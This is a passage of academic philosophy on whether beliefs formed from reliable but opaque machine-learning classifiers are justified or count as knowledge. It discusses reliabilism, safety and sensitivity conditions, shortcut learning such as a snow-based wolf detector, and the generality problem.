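Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, makes a related objection to Durán's theory. Durán contrasts his approach with justification by transparency, which he describes as internal to the algorithm. Alvarado holds that features inside an artefact are indispensable to its reliability. He raises two further challenges. The first concerns how warrant is passed on and which properties can justify crediting a system with reliability, and the second concerns the opacity of errors.

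The claim about internal features seems true of what makes a device reliable. A thermometer works because of the mercury and glass inside it. But a nurse doesn't have to know about the mercury to be justified in believing that a patient has a fever. Knowing how the thermometer works matters more once it has given a wrong reading and somebody has to decide whether to trust the next one. Repeating the run, as Durán advises, can show that an error was systematic, but not what caused it. A hospital that can't find the cause may have to stop using the model altogether, when insight might have shown that only one scanner was affected.

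### Smart and colleagues on moral justification

Smart, James and colleagues (2020) grant reliabilists nearly everything they want about justified belief, despite titling their paper *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*. Their example is an expert bird-watcher who identifies a pink-spotted flycatcher at a glance. The expert couldn't describe the mental steps, but is justified because the method is reliable, whereas a novice who guesses correctly is not. They think the same applies to a well-trained bird classifier, and that demands to explain such models are probably misplaced when the only concern is whether to believe them. They also warn that a model needs continued checking to make sure it still suits the people it serves, because populations change.

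Their objection concerns decisions that can greatly affect someone's life. COMPAS, a program used in American criminal justice, estimates how likely a prisoner is to be arrested again. A prisoner who gets a longer sentence because of a high score can't argue with the program or tell it about special circumstances. Smart and colleagues argue that such decisions need a moral justification, which requires that people can contest them and that somebody is accountable for them. They recommend building human procedures around the model to make this possible.

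This case is almost entirely moral. A secret court that never let the accused speak would treat people unjustly, even if it were nearly always right about who is guilty. But anyone who knew its record would have good reason to believe its verdicts. Giving the accused a hearing would improve the court, though it need not make the verdicts more accurate.

Two of the complaints are partly epistemic. If a prisoner knows something relevant that the program ignored, a judge who relies on the score alone is missing evidence. But a judge who has heard that evidence and disregards it already fails Goldman's condition, at least if thinking it through would have changed the judge's mind. Smart and colleagues also complain that a risk score describes a group of similar people and can't explain why a particular person is likely to be arrested again. That is true, but it is also true of a simple table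 of re-arrest rates by age, which has no hidden workings. Insight into the model would not remove this objection, which is to judging individuals by statistics.

### The model and the phenomenon

People can easily mistake insight into a model for insight into the thing it predicts. Oh and Jin argue that we cannot conclude that a pattern in brain scans plays a part in a disease just because a network predicts the disease accurately and a faithful explanation shows that the network relies on that pattern.

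Oh and Jin treat reliability and faithfulness as different kinds of verdict. To call a model reliable is to endorse it as a guide to what happens in the world, which gives people some reason to believe its next prediction. To call an explanation faithful is only to say that it describes the model correctly. Neither involves comparing how the model works with how the phenomenon works, so even together they can't show how the phenomenon is structured, by which Oh and Jin mean how its causes and mechanisms fit together.

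In their most extreme case, two models give the right output for every possible input, but only one has the same internal structure as the phenomenon. For example, one program might calculate the length of the day by simulating a tilted Earth going round the Sun, while another looks up the date and latitude in a complete table. If both are always right, they are equally reliable, and one could describe each with perfect faithfulness. But only the description of the simulation would show why days are longer in summer.

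In less familiar cases, a scientist wouldn't know which kind of model they had. If they happened to have the matching model and took the phenomenon to have the same structure, their belief would be true. With the other model, the same reasoning would have led to a false belief, even though reliability and faithfulness would have been just as high. Oh and Jin conclude that the true belief would be lucky and would not be knowledge.

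Oh and Jin accept that building known causes into the model from the start can avoid the problem, but point out that the designers are then supplying the knowledge about the world. The approach also works only down to the level of detail the designers specify. Below that, the model may produce its outputs in some other way.

This makes it hard for explanationists to say how much to require. Insight into the model alone is too little. The maps of the COVID-19 networks marked the side markers and the lungs in the same way, and people could tell that the markers were irrelevant only because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for. But requiring the model to work as the phenomenon does would be too much, because the table of day lengths doesn't, and anyone planning a picnic can rely on it. Oh and Jin agree that prediction alone needs no such match. They think a model's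 record of agreeing with the world justifies believing its predictions, but only for the populations on which people have validated it, so a doctor at a hospital with a very different population can't appeal to that record.

### How much insight would be enough

The projection argument, if sound, requires knowledge of the main features a model uses and some idea of what could break their link with the right answer. For the snow rule, one sentence can state both. For a large medical model, we may not know even this much. Grote discusses a network that Tomašev and colleagues built in 2019 to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They sensibly tested how its predictions changed when they set individual variables to zero. But the network used a great many variables, and medicine doesn't yet know enough about many diseases to say which links are causal and which are accidental. When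 we lack this insight, varied testing may be the only evidence left.

The defeat argument requires much less. A user needs an answer to any good reason for doubt that has come up, but doesn't need insight in advance. A test can sometimes provide that answer.

The comparison with designed instruments would set by far the most demanding standard for networks. People would have to know the general rules a network follows and when each rule holds. Duede (2022) saw no good reason to believe that networks even contain rules people could understand. By that standard, hardly anyone would be justified in believing the output of any large network, even one that has been right for years. This seems too strict, and Duede himself rejects the conclusion.

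Explanationists could relax their view so that not every user needs the insight. Duede gives the example of a physicist who believes a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and other mathematicians reviewed the proof. The physicist can't follow the proof but, on Duede's account, is justified because somebody has checked it. Similarly, a ranger could rely on a certifier who knows which features the detector uses and why they indicate wolves. This form of explanationism is much more plausible, since rangers would need no more understanding than people expect of patients or airline passengers. It still requires the chain of trust to end with someone who has insight into the model, whereas a pure reliabilist would let it end with someone who has only tested the model well.

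## The knowledge view: correct answers that are too lucky

Pure reliabilists and explanationists can agree that a ranger who trusts the snow rule has an unjustified belief. On the knowledge view, the belief may well be justified, but the ranger lacks knowledge even when the answer is correct, because it is correct by luck.

### The stopped clock and the fake barns

In an example that goes back to Bertrand Russell, someone glances at a clock that shows 8:14 and concludes that it is 8:14. The belief is true, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. The person has good grounds for the belief, since clocks are usually right, but hardly anyone would say that the person knows the time. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, most epistemologists before 1963 thought that knowledge was justified true belief. That year Edmund Gettier published two examples with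 the same structure as the clock, and philosophers have argued ever since about what else knowledge requires.

In 1992, Mylan Engel distinguished being lucky to get evidence, which he argued is compatible with knowledge, from being lucky to be right given that evidence, which he argued is not. Suppose a bank robber's mask slips for a moment, and the teller sees that the robber is the bank's president. The teller was lucky to see the robber's face but, having seen it, was not lucky to be right. The person looking at the clock had ordinary evidence, and only chance made the resulting belief true. A ranger who happens to receive a detector that responds to the animal's shape, rather than one with the same test report that responds to snow, is like the teller and can still know that there is a wolf.

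In 1976 Goldman discussed a driver passing through countryside full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns. The driver happens to look at one of the few real barns and believes that it is a barn. The driver has good eyesight, and a real barn caused the belief. Many philosophers still deny that the driver knows it is a barn, because a glance at almost anything else in the area that looks like a barn would have led to a false belief. The problem comes entirely from the surroundings, which is relevant to classifiers because people move them from one setting to another.

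### Sensitivity and safety

Philosophers have tried to define this kind of luck by asking what would have happened if things had been slightly different. In 1981 Robert Nozick proposed a condition now known as sensitivity. A person knows P by some method only if, had P been false, the person would not have believed P by that method. To apply the test, we imagine a situation in which P is false but which is otherwise as similar as possible to the actual one. The clock-watcher fails the test because, had it been 8:15, the clock would still have led them to believe it was 8:14.

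Requiring knowledge to be sensitive has two well-known problems. The first is that it rules out some things we seem to know. Most of us know that the 72 golfers in a tournament won't all score a hole-in-one on the same difficult hole, but this belief is insensitive, because we would still hold it if by some miracle they were all going to do it. The second is that someone can know something without knowing what follows from it. Someone sitting in a coffee shop can have a sensitive belief that they are there, because if they were at the grocery store they would notice. But their belief that they are not at home in bed, dreaming of a coffee shop, is insensitive, because they would still believe it if they were dreaming. On Nozick's view, they would know that they are in the coffee shop without knowing that they are not in bed dreaming of it.

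Safety turns the question round. It starts from the person's belief in P and asks whether that belief could easily have been false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* sets out three main versions:

- Ernest Sosa (1999): if the person believed P, P would be true.
- Timothy Williamson (2000): someone who knows "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case".
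- Duncan Pritchard, building on an analysis of luck from 2005: the belief is true in most nearby situations in which the person forms it in the same way, and in all the very close ones.

Sosa and Williamson allow no false belief in any close situation, while Pritchard allows a few in the less close ones. The beliefs about the clock and the barn seem to fail all three versions. But if the driver thinks "that is a barn", the belief passes Sosa's version, because that particular building could not have been a façade. It still fails Williamson's and Pritchard's versions, which also count false beliefs that the driver could easily have formed about other buildings.

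### One photograph of a wolf

Suppose a ranger who can't tell wolves from huskies photographs the first animal to appear, which is a wolf on snow. The snow rule outputs "wolf", and the ranger believes that the animal photographed was a wolf. If a husky had stood on the same snow, the rule would still have output "wolf" and the ranger would have been wrong. Whether this makes the belief insensitive or unsafe depends on how close that alternative is. The belief is insensitive if a husky on snow is the closest alternative to the wolf, and unsafe if a husky on snow is a close alternative at all.

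| Where the ranger took the photograph | Closest alternative to the wolf | Sensitive? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve with no dogs for hundreds of miles | Husky on snow, there by some freak chance | No | Yes |
| Farm whose dogs stay in the stable | Farm dog on straw | Yes | Yes |
| The same farm, on a route that sled teams often use | Farm dog on straw | Yes | No |
| Sled-dog kennel that a wolf has wandered into | Husky on snow | No | No |

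Every row has the same photograph and the same answer from the rule. Whether the ranger meets these conditions for knowledge therefore depends on dogs outside the picture, and the ranger could not find out by studying the picture more carefully.

The table also relies on assumptions about which alternatives are close, and there is no formula for deciding this. Williamson holds that we can't define closeness without relying on judgements about who knows what. If so, safety can't settle a disputed case by itself. Suppose a sled team passes the farm once a month. Someone who thinks the ranger knows will treat the team's passing as a remote possibility, and someone who thinks otherwise will treat it as a close one.

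### Reliable models and the Blue Bus

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, gives the fullest defence of the knowledge view for machine learning. For Vandenburgh, to trust a model is to treat its output as sufficient for belief. Vandenburgh accepts that a reliable model's output can justify belief, and thinks that people who tie justification to evidence could agree when the user has no evidence against the output. But Vandenburgh holds that a model deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

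Vandenburgh imagines a COVID-19 detector that relies partly on the space above the patient's shoulders, as DeGrave's networks did, but is reliable anyway. When it answers correctly, it does so partly because of how the patient happened to be standing. The case resembles the stopped clock, except that the detector's method itself depends on luck, whereas reading clocks is a good method that fails when someone has the bad luck to meet a broken one. Vandenburgh therefore prefers to compare the detector to a hypothetical court case.

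Suppose a bus causes a crash, and the only evidence about who owns it is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. A court that always blamed the company in such cases would be right about 80% of the time. But most people think the court should not hold the company liable on this evidence, and should keep looking for witnesses. The 80% figure is about the city's buses in general and has no direct connection with this crash.

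Vandenburgh gives two reasons for thinking that some models provide evidence of this kind. A model that hardly ever reports a rare disease will nearly always be right, even if its answers have nothing to do with the disease. And developers mostly train models to be accurate, by whatever means, so a model may learn only what usually accompanies the right answer. (Vandenburgh adds that a model trained for accuracy may sometimes learn the right features as well.)

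The comparison fits the first sort of model best. A model that calls everybody healthy uses no information about the patient, just as the bus statistic contains none about the crash. The snow rule does use the photograph, but its step from "on snow" to "wolf" is statistical, much like the step from "a bus in this city" to "a Blue Bus". However, a doctor who infers flu from a fever and a cough in January also relies on a statistical association, so the knowledge view needs some way to distinguish the doctor's inference from the court's.

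Vandenburgh argues that the user needs knowledge because it is what entitles people to stop inquiring and act. We should not trust someone who tells us things they know 90% of the time and makes things up the other 10%, even though most of what they say is true. That is plausible about trust, but people often act reasonably without knowledge. For example, doctors give antibiotics for suspected meningitis before the test results arrive, because waiting could be fatal.

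Vandenburgh also appeals to the stronger principle that it is appropriate to believe only what one knows. This principle is risky for anyone who wants to use the knowledge view to defend reliabilism, because if the ranger should not hold the belief, it is unclear what calling it justified adds.

### Which alternatives are near

Safety would be easier to apply to image classifiers if one could calculate how close an alternative situation is to the actual one. Vandenburgh shows that averaging the differences between two images' pixel values is not a reliable way to do this, because the result can be too large or too small. If a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, many pixels change even though the situation is nearly the same. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of an infected patient's, the average difference between the copy and the original is zero,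 even though a lot would have to happen for that situation to arise.

Vandenburgh suggests using probability instead, so that an alternative is near if it is likely enough given the model's answer. For example, a detector might tell COVID-19 patients from healthy people but mistake SARS, a related disease, for COVID-19. Its COVID-19 diagnoses can be safe where SARS is very rare. At a hospital where SARS is common, all of them are unsafe, including the correct ones, because the patient could easily have been someone with SARS.

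To see how much the location matters, suppose two hospitals each use the detector to test 10,000 patients, and it flags everyone who has either disease and nobody else.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with COVID-19 | 500 | 500 |
| Patients with SARS | 1 | 100 |
| Chance that a flagged patient has SARS | 0.2% | 17% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.99% | 99% |

A COVID-19 patient might have the same X-ray and get the same correct diagnosis at hospital A or hospital B. If the threshold were 5%, for example, the diagnosis would be safe at A but unsafe at B, even though the detector is at least 99% accurate at both.

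A reliabilist can explain this too. Only 83% of the positive results at hospital B are right, so the process of believing a positive result there is much less reliable than the model is overall. When probability determines which cases count as near, safety looks a lot like reliability measured over a narrower set of cases.

Vandenburgh's treatment of shortcuts doesn't fit this proposal very well. A model might distinguish gulls from warblers, which live on land, by the water behind the gulls. Vandenburgh says that its correct answers are unsafe, even if it is very reliable in practice, because it would also call a warbler over the same water a gull. But if warblers almost never appear over water, that alternative is very unlikely, and by the standard of the SARS example it is not near.

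Vandenburgh recognises in a note that birds and backgrounds are not independent, and suggests treating them as if they were because one can change each separately. But being able to paste a warbler onto a picture of a lake doesn't mean that the user could easily have come across one. If being able to imagine the change were enough, SARS would be a near alternative at both hospitals. Defenders of the knowledge view could measure nearness by probability, but then a model can use a shortcut and still give safe answers wherever conflict cases are rare enough. They could instead count every change of background as near, which would let them object to all shortcuts, but they could no longer explain why the same diagnosis is safe at one hospital and unsafe at another.

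Vandenburgh also uses probability to assess deliberate attacks. Researchers have changed some classifiers' answers by altering a single pixel. Vandenburgh thinks a model can provide knowledge without resisting every such trick, as long as attacks are unlikely where people use it. People can be fooled too, for example by a mule painted to look like a zebra. A hospital can make attacks unlikely by controlling who has access to its images, but nobody can do the same for posts on social media.

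### An irrelevant feature that does no harm

Vandenburgh gives a small example of a model that uses an irrelevant feature but never gives an unsafe answer. Its inputs, x and y, are each 0 or 1, and its task is to report x. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and answers "1" if z is greater than 0.5 and "0" otherwise.

| x | y | z | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
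| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |

If x is 0, z is 0 whatever y is. If x is 1, y can raise z from 1 to 1.3, but both values are above 0.5. The model is right in all four possible cases, so its answers could not have been wrong. Yet y has nothing to do with x, and when both are 1, an explanation of the answer could reasonably list y among the contributing features. Vandenburgh concludes that such an explanation is only defeasible evidence of a problem, meaning that further information can override it.

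The example depends on the number 0.3. If it were −0.6 instead, z would be 0.4 when x and y are both 1, and the model would wrongly answer "0". If the number is c, z is 1 + c for that input, so the model answers it correctly as long as c is greater than −0.5. Relying on an irrelevant feature does harm when it pushes the score across the threshold, as the ink did when it made a melanoma detector flag harmless moles. We can tell that y is harmless here because there are only four possible inputs to check, whereas nobody can check every possible X-ray.

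This is a problem for anyone who thinks that using an irrelevant feature is enough to make a model's answers defective. Explanationists can reply that the user needs to know that y is harmless, and learns this by working through the table. A pure reliabilist will say that this insight was useful only because it established that the model is always right.

### Problems with safety

A reliabilist about justification can accept everything Vandenburgh says about safety, because safety is a condition on knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman himself held in 1986 that knowledge requires a method that is reliable both in general and about the particular proposition in question. Vandenburgh agrees with reliabilists that justification depends on how reliable a model is where people use it, not on its score in a curated test. The two sides differ mainly over whether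 justified belief is enough for trust.

A more serious difficulty is that safety doesn't require the right reasons. Vandenburgh's *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge* discusses a broken thermometer that happens to show the correct temperature of a substance that would have exploded at any other temperature. Someone who reads the thermometer could not easily have been wrong, but doesn't know the temperature, because the reading has nothing to do with the temperature. Schwarz's *Epistemic luck* makes the general point that if something could hardly have been otherwise, any true belief about it is safe, however the person arrived at it. The ranger in the reserve without dogs has a safe belief for much the same reason. So if something is wrong with relying on snow there, safety doesn't explain what.

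Safety can also fail to explain cases like the Blue Bus. Suppose someone has stolen your phone, and the thief must be either Jake or Barbara. You believe Jake did it only because men steal 90% of stolen phones. Jake is a habitual thief, and Barbara is so rich that stealing has never crossed her mind. Your belief is true and could not easily have been false, but you still don't know that Jake did it. Ochoa (2025) argues in *Safety, Lotteries, and Failures of the Imagination* that no reasonable version of safety can deal with every such statistical case.

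Other philosophers deny that knowledge requires safety. Guindon (2025), in *Luck and normative achievements*, describes a gallery owner who plans to paint her red walls white and make them look red with coloured spotlights. The shop sells her blue paint by mistake, so she leaves the walls and lighting as they are. A guest who sees the red walls surely knows that they are red. But if the shop had sold her the right paint, the guest would have believed the same thing and been wrong.

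Guindon also finds the usual argument for safety circular. People defend safety by pointing out that the driver doesn't know that the building is a barn, and then use safety to explain why the driver doesn't know. Not everyone agrees that the driver lacks knowledge. Guindon cites a study by Colaço and colleagues (2014) in which older people were less likely than younger ones to say that someone in such a case knows.

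In a companion paper, Vandenburgh proposes a repair called causal safety. Under this condition, a possible break in the causal link between the evidence and the fact prevents knowledge only if it has actually happened or is likely, however near the alternative is. Something other than the temperature produced the thermometer's reading, so the reader doesn't know the temperature. The guest in the gallery does know, because nothing interfered with the guest's view and trick lighting is rare.

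This comes closer to requiring the right reasons. It also allows for indirect links, in which one cause produces both the evidence and the fact. If winter brings both snow and wolves into a valley, snow might support knowledge that an animal there is a wolf. It presumably would not if snow and wolves appeared together only because someone chose the photographs that way. But causal safety has an odd consequence, which Vandenburgh accepts. If 50 people promise to come to a party and each has a 10% chance of not turning up, the belief that all 50 will come can be causally safe, provided that a 10% risk counts as small enough to ignore. The chance that they all come is only about 0.5%, so a reliabilist would be unlikely to call that belief justified.

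Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, draw a much broader conclusion than Vandenburgh. They consider a doctor who uses an opaque but reliable AI system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. They argue that the doctor doesn't know that a correct prediction is correct, because the system might malfunction, the doctor can't check its output, and the stakes are high. Their version of safety depends on whether the belief could easily be false relative to the doctor's own perspective, even when the doctor has evidence that the system is reliable. This view would deny knowledge to users of good models as well as users of models with shortcuts, so it supports something like explanationism about knowledge but doesn't help to distinguish a detector that uses the lungs from one that uses the patient's shoulders.

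### Success through competence

In 2007 Sosa defended a different condition, that knowledge is success through competence. He compares a belief to an archer's shot. If one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back, the arrow hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. Sosa calls a belief apt if it is true because of the believer's ability.

Unlike safety, this condition directly addresses why an answer is correct. When the snow rule labels a wolf correctly, it succeeds because it is good at detecting snow and the wolf was standing on some. In the reserve without dogs, its answers are safe but, on the most natural reading, not apt. The belief of the driver looking at the real barn is apt but not safe. Guindon points out that the driver succeeds through a real ability to recognise barns, so someone who thinks that competence is enough for knowledge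 should say that the driver knows.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies Sosa's distinction to language models that do the right thing but explain it incorrectly. It classifies these successes as accurate but not apt. A false explanation is weak evidence that a success was not apt. People recognise a friend's face through a real ability, but they often have no idea how they do it and may give a wrong account if asked. To find out whether a model succeeded through luck, one has to test what its answer depended on.

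Competence is also hard to define without bringing reliability back in. An archer is competent if they usually hit the target in suitable conditions, such as daylight and moderate wind. By that standard, using the snow rule could count as a competence for recognising wolves where only wolves walk on snow. Anyone who denies this has to explain why those conditions are unsuitable, or why recognising wolves by snow is not a way of recognising wolves.

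### Errors no human would make

Some of Vandenburgh's opponents think that the kind of errors a model makes can weaken justification as well as knowledge. In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) build on Humphreys's challenge to reliabilism. In one of Humphreys's examples, a man called Roger nearly always identifies cubes in photographs correctly, but very occasionally calls one a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks such a mistake would undermine our confidence that Roger's other beliefs about cubes are justified.

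Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an error strange if it results from a change in the input that people would not notice or would consider irrelevant, and if it seems wildly wrong to anyone who knows the right answer. In a famous case, researchers made tiny alterations to a photograph of a panda, and a classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Strange errors also occur with unaltered photographs.

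Rathkopf and Heinrichs ask us to imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and thinks a patient can have chemotherapy. An AI system that is right in 990 out of 1,000 disagrees. Reliabilism implies that the system's answer is better justified. They deny that this follows, because counting errors leaves out what the errors are like. We rarely need to think about this with human experts, since we make similar mistakes ourselves and have a rough idea of when to expect them.

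The example is less convincing than it looks. If the two success rates are all we know, we should expect the system to be right about this patient, however bizarre its other mistakes. Its strange errors still matter, because colleagues often know which cases an oncologist finds difficult and can ask for a second opinion, whereas nobody may know when to double-check the system. A reliabilist can agree that this is a good reason to look for more evidence about the patient.

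The argument also applies to few of the documented shortcuts, because a model can be right for the wrong reason and still make only ordinary-looking mistakes. Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that a model can be wildly wrong when it only has to decide whether a disease is present, as most of the X-ray networks did. The snow rule's mistakes meet their first condition, since snow is irrelevant, but not the second, because people also confuse huskies with wolves.

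Vandenburgh replies briefly that strange errors are not unique to machines. Mistaking papier-mâché for a barn would seem very strange to anyone who paid attention to what the two are made of. On this view, what matters is how likely the user is to meet such an error. Rathkopf and Heinrichs could answer that nobody can anticipate what strange errors will look like, but a hospital can still estimate how often they happen from a random sample of its own cases.

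## Over which cases should reliability be measured?

A hospital that estimates a model's error rate from a random sample of its own patients has chosen to measure reliability over those patients. It might have got a very different rate if it had sampled only patients without chest drains, or patients from every hospital in the country. Reliabilists who say that the snow rule was never reliable need a principled way to choose the cases without first seeing where the rule fails.

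### One belief, many types of process

In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) give the example of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is one near the house. The events in Smith's eyes and brain that led to this belief happened only once, so they have no success rate. Only a process type, a general kind of process that can happen again, has one. But these events belong to many types, including forming a belief by sight, judging a tree by its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window). People are mostly right when they go by sight, but mostly wrong about the species of trees behind solid obstructions. The generality problem is that reliabilism doesn't determine whether Smith's belief is justified until someone specifies which type counts.

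Conee and Feldman argue that a solution must follow a general rule, because otherwise anyone can pick a type that suits the verdict they already favour. Someone who says that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, and identifies the suitable type after each race, has explained nothing. The rule also must not bring in a different theory of justification. A philosopher could recognise only two types, belief based on adequate evidence and belief based on inadequate evidence, and get sensible verdicts. But then the quality of the evidence, not reliability, would explain the verdicts.

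Other theories of justification face the generality problem too. Bishop (2009) argues in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem* that any plausible theory must let people justify a belief by reflecting that they reached it in a highly reliable way. Suppose a ranger reasons that the detector is right 95% of the time, so this animal is probably a wolf. Anyone who accepts this reasoning has to explain why 95% is the relevant figure, rather than the detector's success rate in snow or at dusk. So explanationists can't defeat reliabilism just by pointing to the problem, though it is more urgent for pure reliabilists, who can appeal only to reliability.

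Conee and Feldman note that reliabilists must choose a type of process and also say in which situations it has to succeed. For models that use shortcuts, the choice of situations may matter more than the choice of type.

### The snow rule's success rates

Suppose three places each have as many wolves as huskies, and every animal stands on either snow or grass.

| Where the photographs come from | Wolves on snow | Huskies on grass | Snow rule's accuracy |
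|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Plateau, where snow is unrelated to species | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Sanctuary, where the valley's pattern is reversed | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Nine parts valley, one part plateau | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

The rule works the same way everywhere. If justification required 90% reliability, a ranger who worked in both the valley and the plateau could be justified in a belief about a plateau wolf if we pooled the photographs from the two places, but not if we kept them apart. The pneumonia network's score depended on a similar choice, because pneumonia was much more common at one of its hospitals.

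Now take 1,000 wolves and 1,000 huskies from the valley and sort them by animal and background.

| | On snow | On grass |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves | 950, all classified correctly | 50, all classified incorrectly |
| Huskies | 50, all classified incorrectly | 950, all classified correctly |

The rule correctly classifies 95% of the wolves, 95% of the huskies, 95% of the animals on snow and 95% of those on grass. Its reliability is therefore the same whether we group the cases by animal or by background. If we group them by both, the rule is always right in some groups and always wrong in the others.

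### When reliability collapses into truth

In 2004 the philosopher James Beebe proposed a statistical way to find the relevant type of belief-forming process. In *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, Dutant and Olsson (2013) explain the proposal and argue that it fails. Beebe first requires all members of a type to solve the same information-processing problem, by the same algorithm, using the same basic cognitive capacities. This still allows types with irrelevant details, such as perception by middle-aged men on Wednesdays. Beebe therefore divides the type by every feature that changes the probability of a true belief and ignores the rest. Good light becomes part of the type because it makes sight more accurate, while the day of the week is left out because it presumably has no effect. The relevant type is the broadest one that contains the process behind the belief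 and can't be divided further in a way that changes the probability of a true belief.

The snow rule is right about the 1,900 photographs in which the animal stands on its usual background and wrong about the 100 in which it does not. Dividing either group further would not be useful, so Beebe's method selects these two as the types. The process behind an answer is then perfectly reliable whenever the answer is correct and perfectly unreliable whenever it is incorrect.

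Dutant and Olsson prove that this always happens if the method selects a type at all. Any type that contains both true and false beliefs can be divided into the true ones and the false ones, and that division changes the probability of truth. Every true belief would therefore be justified, including lucky guesses, and no false belief would be.

A stricter standard for dividing a type doesn't help. If a feature counts only when it moves reliability across a threshold such as 90%, the conflict cases still qualify, because they take the snow rule from 95% to zero. Requiring a change of at least 10 or even 30 percentage points doesn't help either. Every success rate is at least 50 points from 0% or from 100%, so separating the true beliefs (100%) from the false ones (0%) always produces a large enough change.

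A more promising repair comes from the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon, whose work on probability inspired Beebe's method. Salmon excluded features that one can't identify without referring to the outcome, which here is the truth of the belief. Dutant and Olsson reply with an example in which a less competent Smith calls any tree with fairly big leaves a maple. His method may be right most of the time near maple trees. One can seemingly identify the feature of being near maple trees without referring to the truth of his belief, so it can become part of the type, and the method then counts as reliable. Yet Dutant and Olsson think his belief is clearly unjustified.

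A pure reliabilist could reject that verdict and argue that if Smith never leaves a maple wood, the method works, just as the snow rule works where only wolves walk on snow. This reply is consistent, but it means people who disagree about shortcuts will also disagree about which solutions to the generality problem are acceptable.

Dutant and Olsson also point out that Beebe's method may select more than one type. Suppose a detector fails only when a photograph is both dark and blurred. It is always right about bright photographs and about sharp ones, and neither group includes the other. A bright, sharp photograph belongs to both groups, and nothing determines which is the relevant type. Combining them into "bright or sharp" gives a single type, but that type is just the set of photographs the detector gets right.

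### Why other solutions use broader types

In 2006 Juan Comesaña proposed that the relevant type is forming a belief with a particular content on the basis of particular evidence. For a ranger who knows nothing else, this means believing that an animal is a wolf because the detector's output is "wolf". The evidence is the same whether the animal on the snow is a wolf or a husky, so the type includes both cases. A ranger who noticed the animal's husky-like face would have further evidence, and the type would be narrower.

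Because Comesaña's types depend on content, they separate "wolf" answers from "husky" answers, which matters when wolves are rare. Suppose there are 100 wolves and 1,900 huskies, and 95% of each stand on their usual background. The snow rule is right about 95 wolves and 1,805 huskies, so its accuracy is still 95%. But 95 of its 190 "wolf" answers are about huskies. A ranger who believes a "wolf" answer is therefore using a process that is right only half the time, while "husky" answers are right 99.7% of the time.

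In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons defines types of process by how people process information. Two beliefs come from the same type of process if the believers used the same step-by-step procedure under the same parameters. A parameter is a psychological variable, such as attention or the contrast of the image on the retina, that affects processing in a lawlike way. These types can be very narrow, since looking in dim light differs from looking in good light. But recognising a dog and recognising a cat may belong to the same type if one mechanism does both. The truth of a belief doesn't affect how anyone processes information, so it isn't a parameter, and Lyons avoids collapsing reliability into truth.

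Lyons accepts that some beliefs are then equally justified even though they differ in how likely they are to be true. If someone identifies all birds by one procedure but is much better with some species than with others, their beliefs about all the species may be equally justified. To defend this, Lyons imagines someone who multiplies numbers by adding them. This person will correctly conclude that 2 × 2 is 4, and the method would be perfectly reliable if we measured it only on that problem, but nobody would call the belief justified.

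If we extend Lyons's approach to computers, the snow rule is a single process, because it checks every photograph for snow. That process classifies a wolf on snow correctly and a husky on snow incorrectly. If one ranger's detector responds to snow and another's responds to shape, the two rangers would be using different processes. On Comesaña's approach, they might be using the same one, since both believe the output of a detector with a good test report. Lyons objects that Comesaña ignores how the believer gets from the evidence to the belief.

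Everyday descriptions of how people form beliefs are broad too. Beddor reports an experiment in which Jönsson showed people clips from the television series *CSI* and *CSI: Miami* and asked how a character had come to believe something. For 12 of the 16 questions, more than half the participants used the same verb. Most people would probably say the ranger believed the detector, without mentioning the snow.

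Broad types prevent the collapse, but they leave open whether to measure reliability in the valley, on the plateau or in the sanctuary. Lyons treats this as a separate problem and asks what to say about a process that works "over here by these rocks" but not a few feet away.

### Similar inputs and similar answers

Buijsman (2022) addresses this question for people who believe an AI system's output and know little else about it. Almost any image classifier is unreliable when measured over every input it could receive, because many possible images are meaningless static and classifiers usually have no way to answer "I don't know". Classifiers can also fail on realistic images. In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues rotated pictures of vehicles that a classifier had recognised perfectly in their usual positions, and it got 97% of the possible poses wrong. It labelled an overturned school bus as a snowplough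 and a scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute.

Even so, Buijsman thinks people can clearly get justified beliefs from such systems where they work well, so reliability must be measured over a smaller range of cases. One option, based on work by Peter Graham, is to use the normal circumstances in which a process acquired its function. For a classifier, this might mean cases like those in its training data, but developers may have left out normal cases. Using the circumstances the designers intended is no better, because designers can expect too much or too little of a system. The language model GPT-3, for example, turned out to be good at many tasks that its designers had probably not planned for.

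Measuring reliability over every case we ordinarily call normal doesn't work either. Buijsman discusses programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. One was about 99% accurate for white men but only about 65% accurate for the group on which the programs did worst. Although all of these people had normal faces, Buijsman wants to say that a user could be justified in believing the program about a white man but not about someone from the other group.

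His solution restricts the range in two ways. The cases must have similar contents, so if the output is "hammer", we count the cases in which the system answers "hammer" and those in which there really is a hammer, which includes both false alarms and misses. In the example of 2,000 animals where wolves are rare, the relevant cases are the 100 wolves and the 95 huskies that the snow rule mistook for wolves. The rule is right about 95 of these 195 cases, or 49%, although its overall accuracy is 95%.

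The inputs must also be similar to the actual one. Buijsman gives an example of how to measure the distance between two inputs, x and x′:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

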